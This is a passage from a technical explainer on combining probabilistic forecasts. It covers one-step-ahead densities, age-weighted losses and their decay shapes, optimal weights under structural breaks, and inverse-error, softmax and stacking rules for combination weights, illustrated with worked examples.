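Some models need neither refits nor importance sampling. Presicce and Banerjee (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*, combine models of satellite data in which exact formulas update the posterior after each period. The update also produces the one-step-ahead density, which can therefore replace the leave-one-out density in stacking without extra computation. They run many copies of a model in parallel, each with different fixed values for how strongly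 nearby locations resemble each other and for how much of the variation is spatial. Each period they choose the combination weights that maximize the pool's average log score over all past one-step-ahead forecasts. The weights start equal because there are no scores yet.

The procedure took about 1/750 of the time of a conventional simulation-based fit and predicted about as accurately. It weights old and new periods equally, though multiplying each period's term by an age weight would be a small change. Each copy carries forward only its own posterior, never the combined one, so its column in the loss table describes the same forecaster throughout.

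### An index in a published formula

Yao and colleagues define the density that goes into their age-weighted version of stacking. Leaving out the input variables, the formula for observation i and model k is

p_{k,−i} = ∫ p(y_i | y_{1:(i−1)}, θ_k) p(θ_k | y_{1:(n−1)}) dθ_k,

where θ_k stands for the model's parameters, n is the number of observations, and y_{1:(n−1)} means all of them except the last. The 2021 preprint and the later journal version both print it this way. The first factor correctly uses only the data before i. But the posterior in the second factor uses nearly the whole record, including y_i itself. A true one-step-ahead density needs p(θ_k | y_{1:(i−1)}) there.

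Taken literally, the printed formula understates forecast error even more than leave-one-out does, because it keeps the observation being predicted. Suppose a model estimates a constant mean from 11 independent observations with a variance of 1. For observation 6, the expected squared error of a true one-step-ahead forecast is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2. Leave-one-out gives 1 + 1/10 = 1.1. A mean estimated from observations 1 to 10, which include the sixth, gives 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, which is below the minimum of 1 for any real forecast.

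The mistake also favours complicated models. A regression with five coefficients, four of them useless, would have an average squared error of 0.5 on the ten observations used to fit it. It would therefore have a lower loss than the simple mean in the table but forecast new data less accurately.

The index n in the printed formula is almost certainly a slip and should be i. Yao and colleagues describe the quantity as a one-unit-ahead density, and Yao's *Bayesian Aggregation* gives the correct version. In their election example, they also predict each poll using only polls taken at least seven days earlier.

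### Late outcomes and revised data

Defining the available data by date, as in the election example, also prevents errors when forecasts reach several periods ahead. Suppose the baker orders flour using sales forecasts for seven days ahead. On the evening of day T, the forecasts from the previous six days still have no outcomes, so the newest known loss belongs to the forecast made on day T−7. In general, for forecasts h periods ahead, the losses for the previous h−1 forecasts are missing. A back-test that files losses under the day the forecast was made and uses every row before day T would include outcomes from the future. Filing each loss under the date its outcome became available avoids this.

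Bernaciak and Griffin helpfully label each combination weight with both the period it applies to and the last period whose data went into it. These are one period apart for one-step-ahead forecasts and seven days apart for the flour order.

The delay makes the available losses older. If a forecaster's expected loss rises by d every day, forecasting seven days ahead instead of one adds 6d to the size of the bias, whatever the age weights. Chen and colleagues forecast inflation up to 24 months ahead and update the combination weights only as the errors become known. At 24 months, the newest loss available at the end of 2021 came from a forecast made at the end of 2019, before the pandemic.

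Yao warns that a model that is good at short horizons isn't necessarily good at long ones, so each horizon needs its own table of losses, although weighting long-range forecasts by one-step-ahead losses would be quicker. Losses on overlapping h-step forecasts are also correlated, because the same surprise affects several of them. Bürkner and colleagues suggest using only every h-th loss to compute a standard error.

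Revisions add later information to past figures, so a model trained on revised figures uses data that nobody had at the time. Chen and colleagues mostly use series that are not revised in practice, such as exchange rates and market prices. Air-freight prices do get revised, so they use the first release from March 2010 onward, but they had to use the latest version for earlier months. They also avoid seasonally adjusted series where possible, because the usual adjustment of a month's figure uses data from later months. Two trade series were available only in adjusted form, so a small amount of later information remains in the data.

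The UK's consumer price index is an easier target because it has not been revised since 1996. If the outcome is revised, the forecaster has to decide whether to score against the first release or a later one, and apply the same choice to all the forecasts. Scoring against the first release makes losses available sooner. A later release may be closer to what the user cares about, but using it lengthens the delay. In a back-test, a corrected outcome may change the loss table from the date of the correction onward, but it must not change the combination weights for earlier dates.

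### Forecasters who come, go or change

Real loss tables have gaps, because people take holidays and new models arrive. Averaging each forecaster's losses over only the periods they covered can reverse the ranking. In the street festival example, the owner's expected loss was 13 on an ordinary day and 49 on a festival day, against 5 and 41 for the model. Suppose a quarter of days have festivals and the owner never forecasts on those days. The owner's average is then 13 and the model's is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 41 = 14, although the model's expected loss is 8 lower on every day that both of them forecast.

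When two forecasters have records of different lengths, their losses can be compared over only the periods they share, with the age weights rescaled to sum to one over those periods. The effective number of losses can't exceed the number of shared periods, so a new forecaster's combination weight should depend mainly on a default, such as an equal share, until its record grows. Stacking needs a density from every forecaster in each period. If one is missing, the person combining the forecasts can drop that period or divide the remaining combination weights by their sum for that period.

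A developer can give a new model a longer record of losses by running it over old data and refitting it at each step. This is valid only if the model's design was chosen without using the data it predicts. If the developer chose the input variables after studying the last two years of sales, the model's losses for those two years will be too low, even if each refit uses only earlier data. A person's forecasts can't be recreated this way.

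If a supplier replaces a model's forecasting rule on day 100 but keeps the product's name, the losses from days 1 to 99 describe only the old rule. The simplest solution is to open a new column for the new rule and leave its earlier cells empty, or fill them with losses from a proper rerun. Age weights alone handle this poorly because they apply equally to every forecaster, so discounting fast enough to remove the old rule's influence would also discard good evidence about the other forecasters.

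## Choosing the shape of the decay

Once the table holds only genuine one-step-ahead losses, the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give a loss from 50 periods ago relative to the latest one. The baker's weights of 1 to 6 follow one of several common formulas. These formulas differ greatly in how sharply they favour the latest losses, and some retain more history as the record grows.

### Common shapes

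The simplest choice is no decay, π_t = 1. A rolling window gives the latest s losses a weight of 1 and older losses a weight of 0. Its weakness is that the average loss changes abruptly when an unusual loss leaves the window, even if nothing has happened to the forecasters that day. For example, if a public holiday produces a loss 40 higher than usual, it raises the average over a 20-day window by 2, and the average falls by 2 when the holiday drops out.

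Exponential decay, π_t = λ^(T−t), multiplies a loss's weight by the discount factor λ for each period the loss ages. The half-life, the time it takes a weight to halve, is log 0.5 / log λ, which is 13.5 periods for λ = 0.95 and 6.6 for λ = 0.9. Modest changes in λ have large effects. Bernaciak and Griffin calculate that an observation about twelve periods back counts roughly 2% as much as the latest one when λ is 0.7, and 31% as much when λ is 0.9. Because the half-life is measured in periods, λ = 0.95 gives a half-life of about two weeks for a bakery that scores forecasts daily and more than a year for an economist who scores them monthly.

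Exponential decay is also easy to compute. The baker keeps only a running weighted sum of losses for each forecaster and a sum of the weights. Each evening the baker multiplies all the sums by λ, adds each forecaster's new loss to that forecaster's sum, and adds 1 to the sum of the weights. Dividing a forecaster's sum by the sum of the weights gives that forecaster's weighted average loss.

Power growth, π_t = t^p, sets each loss's weight by its period's position in the record. The baker's weights are the linear case, p = 1, and a larger p puts relatively more weight on recent losses.

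Yao and colleagues suggest a quadratic, π_t = 1 + γ − (1 − t/T)², with γ above zero. The newest loss has a weight of 1 + γ and the oldest a weight of about γ, so a larger γ gives the early data more influence. Because γ adds the same amount to every weight, it mixes in equal weighting, which makes up about 13% of the total weight when γ is 0.1 and 60% when γ is 1.

The quadratic is almost flat near the present and mostly reduces the weight of losses from the beginning of the record. In a record of 100 periods with γ = 0.1, a loss 30 periods older than the newest still counts 92% as much, compared with 21% under exponential decay with λ = 0.95. This shape suits the epidemic forecasts in the post *Stacking Covid predictions under CRPS* (2020), which combines them using the continuous ranked probability score, a loss that extends absolute error to probability forecasts. The post proposes 1.5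 − (1 − t/T)², equivalent to γ = 0.5, because forecasters had little data early in the epidemic and all their predictions were noisy. Bosse's R package for the same kind of stacking, *Create Mixture Models From Predictive Samples*, lets users supply their own weights for time points.

The table compares the shapes for a long record of T periods. Yesterday's loss counts as one period old.

| Shape | First and last weight | Mean age | Effective number of losses | Age at which the weight has halved |
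|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 and 1 | T/2 | T | never |
| Window of s | 0 and 1 | (s+1)/2 | s | drops to 0 after s |
| Exponential | λ^(T−1) and 1 | 1/(1−λ) | (1+λ)/(1−λ) | log 0.5 / log λ |
| Linear, t | 1 and T | 0.33T | 0.75T | 0.50T |
| Power, t² | 1 and T² | 0.25T | 0.56T | 0.29T |
| Quadratic, γ near 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.375T | 0.83T | 0.71T |
| Quadratic, γ = 0.1 | 0.1 and 1.1 | 0.39T | 0.87T | 0.74T |
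| Quadratic, γ = 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.45T | 0.97T | T |

Only exponential decay has a true half-life, because only its weight keeps halving at regular intervals. For the other shapes, the last column gives the age at which the weight first falls to half the weight on the newest loss.

Even at its steepest, the quadratic decay keeps 83% of the record's precision and lowers the mean age of the losses only from 0.5T to 0.375T. This correction is too mild to help much if the data change substantially.

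### Fixed and growing memory

Under exponential decay, a loss's weight depends only on its age. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* derives the exact effective number of losses after T periods as (1+λ)/(1−λ) × (1−λ^T)/(1+λ^T). With λ = 0.95, the effective number is 18.4 after 20 periods, when the scheme still behaves much like equal weighting. It reaches 38.5 after 100 periods and then levels off at 39.

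The quadratic and power shapes depend on t/T, the position of a loss within the record, so their weights fall more slowly with age as the record gets longer. With γ = 0.1, the quadratic's effective number is 87 after 100 periods and about 8,700 after 10,000.

The shape of the decay affects how quickly the combination adjusts after a break. Suppose the expected loss gap between two forecasters changes once, at period 80. The losses from before the break shrink to 10% of the total weight after about 45 periods with λ = 0.95, about 250 with the quadratic, and 720 with equal weights. If the break came at period 800 instead, exponential decay would still need 45 periods, but the quadratic would need about 2,500 and equal weights 7,200. A forecaster using the quadratic therefore recovers more slowly from a break when the record is longer.

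Steady drift has a similar effect, since the bias it causes grows with the mean age. If the gap rises by d every period, the bias stays at 20d for λ = 0.95, but under the quadratic it is 39d after 100 periods and 390d after 1,000.

When nothing changes, growing memory is better. If the noise in the loss gap has a standard deviation of 2, the error of an exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.95 never falls below 0.32, however many past losses are available. With the quadratic or equal weights, it falls to about 0.02 after 10,000 periods. Combination weights based on the exponential average therefore keep fluctuating even if the ideal weights are constant.

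A shape based on t/T also makes the weights depend on where the record starts. If the baker adds 100 days of older forecasts to a table of 100 days, the quadratic's weight on the latest 20 days drops from 28% to 14% of the total. With λ = 0.95, the older rows would get a total of 0.6% of the weight. Growing memory is easier to justify when the record has a natural start and never gets very long, such as 40 weeks of polls before an election.

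### A break after 80 of 100 periods

The baker has 100 days of losses for the owner and the model. The expected loss gap, owner minus model, was −1 for the first 80 days and has been +0.5 since then. The noise in the gap is independent from day to day and has a standard deviation of 2. The baker wants to estimate tomorrow's expected gap, which is still +0.5.

Losses from before the break are too low by 1.5 on average, so the bias is −1.5 times the share of weight on the first 80 days. The noise is 2 divided by the square root of the effective number of losses. The root mean squared error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise.

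| Shape | Weight on the last 20 days | Bias | Noise | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | −1.20 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Quadratic, γ = 0.1 | 28% | −1.08 | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| Linear | 36% | −0.96 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.95 | 65% | −0.53 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.9 | 88% | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Window of 20 | 100% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With equal weights, the estimate is precise but wrong. It centres on −0.7 with a noise of only 0.2, so if the noise is normal, the baker would almost never conclude that the model is now better. With the quadratic, the baker would do so less than 1% of the time. With λ = 0.95, the estimate centres almost exactly on zero, and the baker would correctly favour the model 46% of the time. This rises to 76% with λ = 0.9 and 87% with the window of 20.

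If no break has occurred and the gap is constant, the error is all noise, so the noise column also shows how much decay raises the error in that case. The error is 0.20 with equal weights and 0.21 with the quadratic, which is 7% higher. It is 61% higher than with equal weights for λ = 0.95, and more than twice as high for λ = 0.9 or the window. If the gap had been +0.5 all along, the right forecaster would be chosen 99% of the time with equal weights and only 86% of the time with λ = 0.9.

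The window of 20 does well because its length was chosen using the date of the break. A baker who dated the break ten days too late and used a window of 10 would have an error of 0.63, and one who dated it ten days too early and used a window of 30 would have an error of 0.62. Either mistake removes the window's advantage over λ = 0.95, which doesn't require knowing the date.

The best scheme also depends on the size of the change. If the gap had moved by only 0.4, equal weights would have an error of 0.38 and the window of 20 would still have 0.45, so discarding the old losses would increase the error. The linear weights would then be the best scheme in the table, at 0.34, just ahead of λ = 0.95 at 0.35.

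### What theory says about the best shape

The theory of optimal weights concerns a slightly different task. In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) weight past data to estimate a single forecasting model, choosing the weights that minimize the mean squared error of its next forecast. Their simplest model is a mean that may change over time, plus noise. If the loss gap replaces the data, forecasting the next value is the same problem as estimating the next expected gap, so the formulas for this model carry over exactly, provided that the noise in the gaps is independent and has constant variance.

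Their results for regression models apply less widely, mainly to combination weights estimated by regressing the outcome on the forecasts. Also, the weights on past losses that best estimate the gap may not produce the best combined forecast. For example, an estimate with the right sign is enough to pick the better forecaster, even if its size is wrong.

For one break with a known date and size, the best weights form a step, with one constant value before the break and a higher one after it. If the break comes after period B and its size is D standard deviations of the noise, each loss after the break should get 1 + B × D² times the weight of each loss before it. In the baker's example, B is 80 and D is 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the ratio is 1 + 80 × 0.5625 = 46. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.001 for each of the first 80 days and 0.046 for each of the last 20.

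Treating the two stretches as two estimates gives the same answer. The average of the last 20 gaps has no bias and a variance of 4/20 = 0.2. The average of the first 80 has a squared bias of 2.25 and a variance of 0.05, for a mean squared error of 2.3. The combination with the lowest error gives the old average a weight of 0.2 / (0.2 + 2.3) = 8%, or 0.001 for each of the 80 gaps. Its root mean squared error is 0.43, against 0.45 for the window of 20.

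Old losses are still slightly useful even after a large break, and more useful when the break is small or recent. Pesaran and colleagues consider a break of half a noise standard deviation, five observations before the end of a sample of 100. Their weights reduce the mean squared forecast error by 10% compared with equal weights, while using only the five latest observations reduces it by 3%. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, had already proposed weights that differ across the intervals between breaks, and found lower errors in simulations.

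If the forecaster uses a window, the best one can include data from before the break. With d periods since the break, its length is d / (1 − 1/(2dD²)), or about 21 days in the baker's example. If the break changes the gap by less than about 0.35, the best window is the whole record. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* derives the same formula for linear models, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by minimizing an upper bound on the error.

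Exponential decay is the best shape when the gap changes a little every period and never tends to return to an earlier level. Pesaran and colleagues model this as a random walk, in which each period's mean is the previous one plus an independent step. With a long record the optimal weights are very close to exponential, and the best λ depends only on the ratio of the step's standard deviation to the noise's:

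step / noise = (1 − λ) / √λ.

An unusually high gap today may come from a real step or from noise that will vanish tomorrow. The best response is to move the estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new observation. Doing this every period produces exponential weights. A decay of λ = 0.95 is ideal when the gap's typical step is 0.051 times the noise. In the baker's example, where the noise is 2, λ = 0.95 would be ideal if the gap typically moved by 0.10 a day, and λ = 0.9 if it moved by 0.21.

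If the gap instead wanders but tends to return to a long-run level, old losses are informative about that level, so the weights should not decay to zero. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) studies weights on past training data when many small random changes shift the distribution from period to period. If the changes are small relative to the sampling noise, the best weights are proportional to the number of observations in each period, which amounts to pooling all the data. If the changes dominate, the best weights depend on how long the changes persist. In one case, the latest period gets a large extra weight and the other periods share the remainder equally. In another, each period's weight is the sum of a constant and a term that decays exponentially with age.

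That mixture corresponds to noisy measurements of a quantity that slowly reverts to its long-run level. If a fraction φ of a deviation from that level survives each period and the exponential part decays at rate λ, the equal part's share is (1 − φ)/(1 − λ), which is 40% for φ = 0.98 and λ = 0.95. As φ approaches 1, the quantity becomes a random walk and the equal part disappears, leaving pure exponential decay. The same reasoning supports a positive γ in the quadratic, although neither γ nor the quadratic itself is derived from this theory.

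### When the date of the break is unknown

Forecasters seldom know when a break happened, so Pesaran and colleagues average the optimal step weights over all possible dates, treating each as equally likely. In a long record, the resulting weights are approximately proportional to −log(1 − t/T) for period t of T, and to log T for the newest period. This approximation does not depend on the size of the break. They conclude that dating a break correctly is generally more important than knowing its exact size.

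With 100 periods the newest loss gets 4.5% of the weight, the twentieth newest 1.6%, and a loss from the middle of the record 0.7%. The effective number is 51. The baker's error would be 0.77 with the break and 0.28 without it, both between the errors for the linear shape and for λ = 0.95. The shape depends on t/T, so it has growing memory. This follows from assuming a single break that could be anywhere in the record, because the likely distance to the break then grows with the record. For a process that breaks every year or so, the assumption is wrong and the memory will become too long.

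The logarithmic shape also results from the more familiar practice of averaging over several windows when the right length is unknown. A window of s periods gives each loss inside it a weight of 1/s, and a loss of age a falls inside every window of at least a periods. Averaged over all window lengths up to T, its weight is proportional to 1/a + 1/(a+1) + … + 1/T, which is roughly log(T/a).

In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick (2011) prove that such an average always has a smaller bias than the full record after a single break. For a sample of 100, they calculate that it also has a lower mean squared error when the break exceeds about 0.2 noise standard deviations. Their figures imply an error of 0.80 in the baker's example if the shortest window is five days.

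In simulations by Pesaran and colleagues, schemes that relied on estimated break dates did well after large breaks, but the logarithmic weights did best when the break was small relative to the noise. When the researchers forecast output growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, the logarithmic weights again improved most on equal weights, and forecasts based on estimated break dates did poorly.

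Exponential weights can approximate the optimal weights for a break whose date is unknown. The closest fits had λ between 0.944 and 0.994, depending on the length of the record and the size of the break, and they generally gave too little weight to the newest observations. One remedy is to average several rates of decay, since a sum of exponentials falls quickly at first and slowly later. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) suggests averaging forecasts that use λ from 0.96 to 0.99, which gives half-lives of 17 to 69 periods.

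There is less evidence on combination weights themselves. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) simulates a process with breaks and estimates combination weights from only the latest 20 or 40 periods. Two of its three estimated combinations performed better than a simple average of the forecasts, without any tuning of the window length.

### Best weights that rise with age

Sometimes the best weights do not favour recent losses, so no choice of π can reproduce them. Suppose the loss gap became noisier at some date but its expected value stayed the same. Pesaran and colleagues show that the weights should then be inversely proportional to the variance. If the noise's standard deviation doubled, each old loss should count four times as much as each new one.

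With two breaks, the best weights may not be highest for the latest regime, even if the noise is constant. One of their examples has 100 periods with breaks after 30 and 60. The mean was 0.5 noise standard deviations below its current level in the first stretch and 1.5 above it in the second. The best weights per period are 0.0136, 0.0046 and 0.0113 for the three stretches. The oldest observations get the most weight because their low values offset the high values from the middle stretch. The effective number of observations is 88 with almost no bias, compared with 40 when using only the latest stretch. The best non-decreasing weights have about twice the mean squared error of the unrestricted ones. But a forecaster would have to know both earlier levels fairly well to get this gain, and estimates of past breaks are rarely that good.

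A gap with a steady trend calls for negative weights. Brown's double exponential smoothing, one of the weight families in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, subtracts old observations to project the trend forward. With a smoothing parameter of 0.05, the counterpart of λ = 0.95, observations more than 40 periods old get negative weights. This removes nearly all the bias from a steady trend, but the effective number falls from 39 to 16. In stacking, negative weights also reward a combination for having scored badly in the distant past, which can mean the optimization problem has no single well-defined best answer.

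## Turning age-weighted losses into combination weights

Age weights reduce each forecaster's past losses to a single weighted average. With weights of 1 to 6, the bakery's average losses were 5.67 for the owner, 4.71 for the spreadsheet and 3.81 for the model. The baker still has to decide how much each should contribute to tomorrow's forecast. Four rules are in common use, and they can produce very different combination weights from the same record and age weights.

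Two forecasters, A and B, have each forecast six periods. From oldest to newest, A's squared errors were 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, and B's were 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. A's probability density at the outcome was 0.4 in the first three periods and 0.1 in the last three, and B's was the reverse. These densities roughly agree with the squared errors, since a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.04 is four times as high one unit from its centre as it is two units away. With a discount factor of 0.8, the age weights from newest to oldest are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33. The three most recent periods, in which B did better, therefore get 66% of the total weight.

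### Inverse squared error

The simplest rule makes each combination weight proportional to the inverse of the forecaster's age-weighted mean squared error, L_k:

w_k = (1/L_k) / (1/L_1 + … + 1/L_K).

A forecaster with twice another's mean squared error gets half the other's weight. At the bakery, the owner gets 0.27, the spreadsheet 0.33 and the model 0.40. In the six-period record, A's average loss is 2.98 and B's is 2.02, so A gets a weight of 2.02/(2.98 + 2.02) = 0.40.

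Bates and Granger proposed this kind of weighting in 1969. One of their versions multiplies each squared error by a factor greater than one, raised to the power of the error's date. This has the same effect as using a discount factor below one, raised to the power of the error's age. Stock and Watson applied the discounted form to quarterly economic data, with up to 73 predictors per country, in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004).

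If the forecasters' errors average zero and are uncorrelated, inverse-error weights give the combination with the smallest expected squared error. Forecasters' errors are usually correlated, but the rule ignores the correlations because they are hard to estimate precisely (Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer, 2018, *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*). For example, 73 forecasters have 2,628 pairwise covariances, and Stock and Watson's data, which run from 1959 to 1999, contain at most 164 quarters from which to estimate them.

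The omission matters most when some forecasters are near-duplicates. Suppose nine of ten forecasters are copies of one model, the tenth is independent, and all have an error variance of 1. The rule gives every forecaster a weight of 0.1, so the copied model gets 90% of the total weight and the combination has an error variance of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Splitting the weight equally between the copied model and the independent forecaster would reduce the error variance to 0.5.

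The rule also depends on the level of the losses, as well as the gaps between them. In the street festival example, the owner's expected loss was 13 and the model's was 5 on an ordinary day, so the owner gets a weight of 0.28. The festival raises both losses by 36, to 49 and 41, and the owner's weight rises to 0.46 although neither forecast has changed. A noisy month that dominates the recent record therefore moves inverse-error weights toward equality without good reason.

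A single freak error can have the opposite effect. If the owner misreads the calendar and misses by 20 loaves, the squared error of 400 will dominate the owner's average until the age weights have shrunk it. Weiss and colleagues describe a more robust variant that ranks the forecasters by mean squared error and makes the weights proportional to the inverse of the rank. The freak error can then lower the owner's rank by only a few places. However, the top forecaster gets twice the weight of the runner-up even when their mean squared errors are nearly equal.

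### Softmax of discounted log scores

For probability forecasts, the usual alternative starts with each forecaster's discounted total log score. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, by exponentiating each number and dividing by the sum of the results. Bernaciak and Griffin define the discounted total as

S_k = (newest log score) + λ × (the one before) + λ² × (the one before that) + …

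and set w_k = exp(S_k) / (exp(S_1) + … + exp(S_K)).

In the six-period record, A's log score is higher than B's by log 4 = 1.39 in each of the first three periods and lower by the same amount in each of the last three. The age weights add up to 1.25 over the first three periods and 2.44 over the last three, so S_A − S_B = (1.25 − 2.44) × 1.39 = −1.65. The odds of A to B are exp(−1.65) = 0.19 to 1, which gives A a weight of 0.16.

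Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010) developed the method in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging* to predict the thickness of a steel strip as it left a rolling mill. They had several candidate models but did not know which was right. They assumed that one model is correct at any time and that the correct model occasionally changes. With K models, a full treatment would need the probability of switching from each model to every other, which means K² unknown numbers. They replaced these with a single discount factor.

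Their recursion has two lines. Let w_k be forecaster k's weight in the forecast for the current period and p_k the probability or density that the forecaster gave to the outcome. Once the outcome is known, compute

u_k = w_k p_k / (w_1 p_1 + … + w_K p_K),

and then the weights for the next forecast,

next w_k = (u_k^λ + c) / [(u_1^λ + c) + … + (u_K^λ + c)].

The first line is Bayes' rule. The second raises the probabilities to a power just below one, which makes them more equal. This allows for the chance that the correct model has changed since the last outcome. The small constant c keeps any weight from reaching zero. Raftery and colleagues call the exponent α and use λ for a separate factor that discounts the data inside each model. They set both to 0.99.

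With equal starting weights, λ = 0.8 and c = 0, the first outcome of the six-period record raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. Flattening lowers it to 0.75, which is A's weight for period 2. A's weights for periods 3 to 7 are 0.88, 0.94, 0.74, 0.43 and 0.21, so two bad periods after three good ones are enough to bring its weight below 0.5.

The recursion ends at 0.21 and the summed formula at 0.16, even though both describe the same method. The reason is the flattening step. With c = 0, substituting the first line into the second gives

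next w_k ∝ (w_k p_k)^λ,

so the newest density enters with exponent λ, the one before it with λ², and so on. *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model* (2022) writes out this product, in which a score i periods old has a weight of λ^i. The summed formula gives it λ^(i−1), so that the newest score counts fully. Raftery and colleagues also derive a sum with a weight of 1 on the newest score, but it describes u_k, the probabilities before flattening.

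The recursion and the summed form give old and new scores the same relative importance, but the log odds between any two forecasters in the recursion are λ times those in the summed form. Bernaciak and Griffin treat the two forms as equivalent, and the difference is negligible when λ = 0.99. When λ = 0.8, however, someone who tunes the discount factor using one form and then applies the other will get weights that are more or less concentrated than intended.

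The recursion can also handle late outcomes. At the rolling mill, the gauge measured each piece of strip 24 samples after it left the rollers. Raftery and colleagues used the latest weights they had, but they point out that one could flatten the weights once for each period of delay. With λ = 0.99, that means raising them to the power 0.99^24 ≈ 0.79.

#### The constant c

Raftery and colleagues set the constant c to 0.001/K and introduced it only to keep a model's weight from rounding to zero after an outlier. Later work often drops it. For example, *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) flattens the weights with λ = 0.99 and no constant. Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis (2019) show in *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* that c affects the speed of adaptation at least as much as the discount factor does.

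They simulated 300 outcomes from three known normal distributions, 100 from each in turn, and used the recursion to identify which one was active. With c = 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, the first model kept practically all the weight throughout. With a factor of 0.9, the weights still missed the second change, because the third model's weight had already been rounded to zero and could not recover. With c = 10^−20, the weights responded to both changes, but with a factor of 0.99 they took about 50 periods to begin moving after the first. With c = 0.001/3 and a factor of 0.99, they adapted faster than with c = 10^−20 and a factor of 0.9, but were also much more variable when nothing changed.

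Bernaciak and Griffin suggest that working with logarithms would remove at least part of the need for c. The expected log scores of the three distributions imply that, with a factor of 0.9 and exact arithmetic, the third model would take the lead about 25 periods after the second change. Rounding therefore fully explains the failure in that case, and logarithms should fix it. With 0.99, the second model would need about 125 periods to overcome the first model's lead, which is longer than its stretch of 100. Better arithmetic wouldn't shorten that wait, but c does, because it limits how large a lead can become. With three models and c = 0.001/3, no lead in log odds can exceed 8. After one model has dominated for a long time, the weights therefore respond faster to new evidence than λ alone would suggest, and they no longer correspond exactly to any sequence of age weights.

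#### How concentrated the weights become

Softmax uses the total of the loss gaps, so a small but steady advantage accumulates. In Geweke and Amisano's study of the US economy, the factor model's average log score was 0.08 per quarter higher than the structural model's. Over 179 quarters this adds up to 14.3, so, without discounting, the structural model's weight is below one in a million. With discounting, a steady gap g makes the log odds in the recursion level off at gλ/(1 − λ). For a gap of 0.08 and only these two models, the log odds level off at 1.5 with λ = 0.95, which gives the factor model 82% of the weight, and at 7.9 with λ = 0.99, which gives it 99.96%.

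The discount factor λ in softmax weights controls both how much older losses count and how strongly the weights favor forecasts with lower losses. Lowering λ to follow a changing process therefore also spreads the weights more evenly, whether or not that is desirable.

### Stacking with age weights

Softmax scores each forecaster separately. Stacking scores the combination, choosing the combination weights that maximise

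π_1 log(w_1 p_{1,1} + … + w_K p_{K,1}) + … + π_T log(w_1 p_{1,T} + … + w_K p_{K,T}),

where p_{k,t} is the density that forecaster k gave to the outcome of period t. The weights must lie on the simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to one. With equal age weights this is the optimal pool of Geweke and Amisano, and the version with π comes from Yao and colleagues.

The objective is concave in the combination weights. The pool's density in each period is linear in the weights, so its logarithm is concave, and a sum of concave functions with non-negative multipliers is also concave. Any local maximum on the simplex is then the global maximum, and a routine that keeps moving uphill will reach the best score. The computation is fast, taking Geweke and Amisano 0.22 seconds for six models and 7,324 days of share returns.

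At the best weights, the age-weighted average of the ratio of a forecaster's density to the pool's density is exactly one for every forecaster with a positive weight, and one or less for every forecaster with zero weight. This condition suggests an algorithm that starts from equal weights and repeatedly multiplies each weight by its forecaster's current average ratio, and no step lowers the score.

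In the six-period example, A's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in the first step and 0.34 in the second, and eventually settles at 0.23. The pool's density is then 0.17 in the early periods and 0.33 in the late ones. The age weights total 0.34 for the early periods and 0.66 for the late ones, so the weighted average ratio of A's density to the pool's is 0.34 × 0.4/0.17 + 0.66 × 0.1/0.33 = 1. B's average ratio is also 1.

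Stacking chooses weights by the performance of the combination, so it can exclude the forecaster with the best record. Geweke and Amisano give an example with two periods. One model gives the outcomes densities of 0.4 and 0.4, a second gives 0.1 and 1.0, and a third gives 1.0 and 0.1. The first has the best total log score, −1.83 against −2.30 for each of the others. But an equal mixture of the second and third has a density of 0.55 in both periods, and moving any weight from that mixture to the first model would lower both densities. Stacking therefore gives the first model no weight, whatever the value of λ, while softmax without discounting would give it the largest weight, 0.44.

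A forecaster's stacking weight is also a poor guide to how much worse the pool would do without it. In Geweke and Amisano's pool for daily share returns, three models had positive weights. Removing the one with the smallest weight lowered the pool's total log score by 31 points, while removing the one with the largest lowered it by only 16, because that model had close substitutes among the others.

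#### Adding a prior

When there are few effective losses, the optimal stacking weights are unstable, and some are often exactly zero. Yao and colleagues treat the stacking objective as a log likelihood of the weights and add a prior that pulls the weights toward each other. They use the posterior mean, which gives every forecaster a positive weight. Their weights can also vary with observed conditions and with the date. Letting the weights vary with the date is an alternative to discounting.

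To include age weights, they replace the sum of log densities with

n × Σ π_t log(w_1 p_{1,t} + … + w_K p_{K,t}) / Σ π_t,

where n is the number of observations. Without a prior, multiplying all the age weights by a constant changes nothing, because the same combination weights maximise the sum. With a prior, it matters. If the π_t were all doubled, the record would count twice as much against the prior, although nobody had learned anything new. Dividing by Σπ_t removes this arbitrary scale, and multiplying by n gives the weighted record the same total influence as the unweighted one. Equal age weights then reproduce the ordinary likelihood.

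The paper doesn't justify this rescaling, which overstates how much information the data contain. The rescaled likelihood treats the record as n equally weighted losses, however small the effective number of losses is. For the quadratic weights that Yao and colleagues suggest, the effective number is 87% of n when γ = 0.1, so the error is small. With λ = 0.95 and 1,000 periods, the effective number is 39, and the posterior standard deviations are too small by a factor of about 5, or √(1000/39), assuming independent losses.

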